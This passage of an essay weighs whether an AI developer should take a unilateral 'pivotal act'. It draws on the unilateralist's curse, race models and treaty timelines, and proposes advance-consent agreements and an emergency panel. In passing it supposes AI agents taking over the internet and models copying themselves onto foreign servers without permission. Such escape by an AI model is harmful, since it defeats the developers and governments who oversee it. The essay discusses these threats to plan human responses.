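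The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a choice of this kind in 1939, when he realized that splitting uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb possible. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared the Germans were already working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. An AI developer that acts because it fears a rival could also be overestimating the threat.

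Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They can share their evidence or defer to the group. They can also adjust their judgment without talking to anyone, by estimating what the act is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and declined. In one version of the model, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever the act seems to do any good, but if four people could act, each should do so only if the benefit they estimate is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. A developer could follow this rule without knowing exactly who its rivals were, but it would need a rough idea of how many there were.

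The curse also applies when any one party can block a good plan. If a plan needs the consent of five governments, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of misjudging it as bad, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues use the veto in the Security Council as an example. Their argument therefore counts equally against requiring everyone's permission and requiring nobody's. A majority vote does far better than either, because three or more of the five governments would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

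All these figures assume that people make mistakes independently. AI companies read the same research and hire one another's employees, so they probably share some errors. If they shared every error, five developers would be no more likely to act wrongly than one, and a majority vote would be no better than a single judge.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and notes that even the paper that named the curse concedes history does not clearly support conformity. Plenty of progress has come from people who ignored prevailing opinion, but most of them could be wrong without doing lasting harm to others, as when a scientist publishes an unpopular theory. A pivotal act is more like Thomas Austin's release of a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. He thought they could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed farmland across much of the country.

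### How accepting unilateral acts affects the race

A rule that lets developers act alone may also make the world more dangerous before any developer acts. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how careful to be. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus caution, wins. The less careful the winner was, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. At the highest level of enmity, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

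In the simplest version of the model, no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If skill varies over the same range as caution, two teams with the highest enmity face a 50 percent risk of disaster, and five such teams face 80 percent. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, both take every precaution and the risk disappears. Real companies won't match these figures exactly, but it makes sense that less enmity would lower the risk, since people take fewer chances when they can accept losing.

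Although the model contains no pivotal acts, it suggests what would happen if people came to accept them. A company that can survive a rival's better product can't survive having its data wiped and its chips ruined, so accepting unilateral acts would raise enmity. Critch argued this when he warned that planning such an act would make rivals hurry. In the waiting model, h would rise for everybody, perhaps for years. If it rose from 0.5 percent a month to 1 percent for two years, the world's chance of surviving those years would drop from 89 percent to 79 percent. That drop is about twice what the developer in the earlier example would gain by acting tonight instead of waiting six months at 2 percent.

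One of Critch's readers doubted that this effect matters much, because companies already have so many reasons to race. He may be right about money and prestige, but governments respond to fear of an attack with much larger budgets.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams learn how skilled both of them are, the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes less care over safety to stay ahead. This is a problem for plans that rely on inspections, which would probably show each side how close the other was. Inspectors could reduce the problem by reporting only whether a laboratory had broken the rules, or governments could agree to slow down before letting inspectors in.

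### Whether governments would ever agree

Wentworth made the strongest claim for acting alone in the debate over Critch's post. He thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others would react. That means at least a factor of 100. Since no chance can exceed 100 percent, his claim can be true only if the chance of getting governments to do the job is 1 percent or less. If that chance is 20 percent, a lone developer is at most five times as likely to succeed.

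Critch repeated his point about the harm done by years of preparation but gave no estimate of his own. He told Yudkowsky that, as an outside observer, he might bet against governments cooperating, but that he did not think giving up on them was productive. That is sensible advice for people whose efforts could change the odds, but it doesn't cover what a developer should do if those efforts fail. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* adds that involving more institutions takes more coordination but may require less extreme risks. In the model's terms, Critch accepts a larger m because he expects a smaller a.

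About a year later, Wentworth wrote that he should lose some credit for his prediction because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work, though they still had not banned it.

In a related discussion, one commenter compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes people immune to all other viruses. The commenter thought releasing it was obviously right, since official approval would take at least a decade and people would die of disease in the meantime. The example assumes that the virus works as described, which trials are supposed to test. Approval can also be much faster when everyone sees the danger. Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine in December 2020, less than eleven months after scientists published the genome of the virus.

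### How fast governments and AI have moved

Arms treaties have usually been much slower. The UN General Assembly called for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in December 1961. Countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty 79 months later, in July 1968, and it took effect in 1970. A wait of 79 months carries a 33 percent chance of catastrophe if h is 0.5 percent a month, and about an 80 percent chance if h is 2 percent.

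Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, in 1987, 13 years after scientists published their warning. The formal negotiations took only about nine months. Most of the delay came earlier, while governments and companies argued over whether the problem was serious. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 helped persuade them that it was.

The Security Council has acted within days. It condemned the attacks of September 11, 2001 the next day, and on September 28 it ordered every country to freeze terrorists' money and make it a crime to fund them. Both votes were unanimous. However, the Council was responding to an attack that everyone had seen, and no permanent member wanted to protect al-Qaeda. A request to stop an unfinished AI in California or Shanghai would meet far more resistance.

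AI is advancing faster than governments can negotiate treaties. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer. In November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

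None of this measures h, since a model that is better at mathematics may help defenders as much as attackers. Even capability is difficult to measure. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

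Still, if Amodei is right that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, a new treaty would almost certainly come too late, but an existing body with the power to act might respond in time.

### Permission given in advance

Governments can do most of the slow work of authorization before an emergency. For example, the United States and Liberia signed a ship-boarding agreement in 2004. If the United States asks to board a suspect ship and Liberia doesn't answer within two hours, the United States may go ahead. The boarding is still authorized because Liberia agreed to this rule beforehand.

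Countries could make similar agreements about AI. Kenya might agree that if a model has copied itself onto servers in Nairobi without its developer's permission, a named agency may disconnect those servers after six hours' notice, unless Kenya objects. The trigger would have to be observable, because a trigger such as "an AI that may become uncontrollable" would leave countries arguing during the emergency over whether it had been met. Kenya should also be able to withdraw from the agreement when there is no emergency. The main gap would be countries that refuse to sign, as with the advance consent that Buchanan and Keohane suggested.

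A written mandate may also fail when someone tries to use it. The African Union's founding treaty lets the union intervene in a member country to stop war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In December 2015, fearing mass killings in Burundi, the union's Peace and Security Council authorized a force of 5,000 and gave the government 96 hours to accept it. Burundi refused, and the following month the union's heads of state decided not to send troops without Burundi's consent. An AI agreement that needed a second political decision during an emergency could fail in the same way.

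A standing emergency panel would help with dangers that no agreement had listed. Its members could be on call at all hours, as Security Council members are. They could also receive regular reports from evaluators inside the AI companies, so they wouldn't have to learn the basics during a crisis. Even if the risk of catastrophe were 2 percent a month, waiting a week for the panel to decide would add only about half a percentage point, so asking the panel would need to improve safety only slightly to be worthwhile. The calculation about the five judges also suggests that the panel should decide by majority and that its members should not all come from the same few companies and governments.

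### Slowing development to make waiting safer

Slowing AI down could make each month of waiting less dangerous, though it would not bring permission any sooner. If it cut h from 2 percent to 1 percent, the break-even in the first example would rise from about 3 months to more than 6.

In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies and some of their employees called for something like a slowdown. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

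Anthropic has taken some small steps by itself. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to Diario TI, Anthropic's Amodei wants the law to require a far longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, when the new model is much more capable, and to let public agencies or licensed testers block training.

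OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's November essay, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Diario TI explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI would leave the standards to an agreement among laboratories. It does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

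The racing model helps explain why companies want such rules to cover everyone. OpenAI says that it lost ground to competitors when it paused in September, and that a laboratory that slows down alone can't tell whether the others are doing the same. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi is harsher about Anthropic, arguing that by racing to superintelligence to set a good example, it pushes others to race as well. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

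A government could require every company in its country to slow down together, but President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September. Without his support, American companies can promise only to restrain themselves, and an agreement among competitors to limit progress might break antitrust law. China would also have little reason to slow down while the American government was telling its own companies to win.

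A slowdown would need less justification than a pivotal act, because a company that delays its own model imposes very little on anyone else. Sick people waiting for a cure may be worse off, but the delay doesn't involve breaking into their computers. A slowdown would help most with authorization if governments used some of the time to set up a panel and sign agreements. Amodei mentions public deliberation as one benefit of a slower pace, though he mainly wants the time for alignment research. Without a panel or agreements, governments could face the next emergency with safer models but still have nobody to ask for permission.
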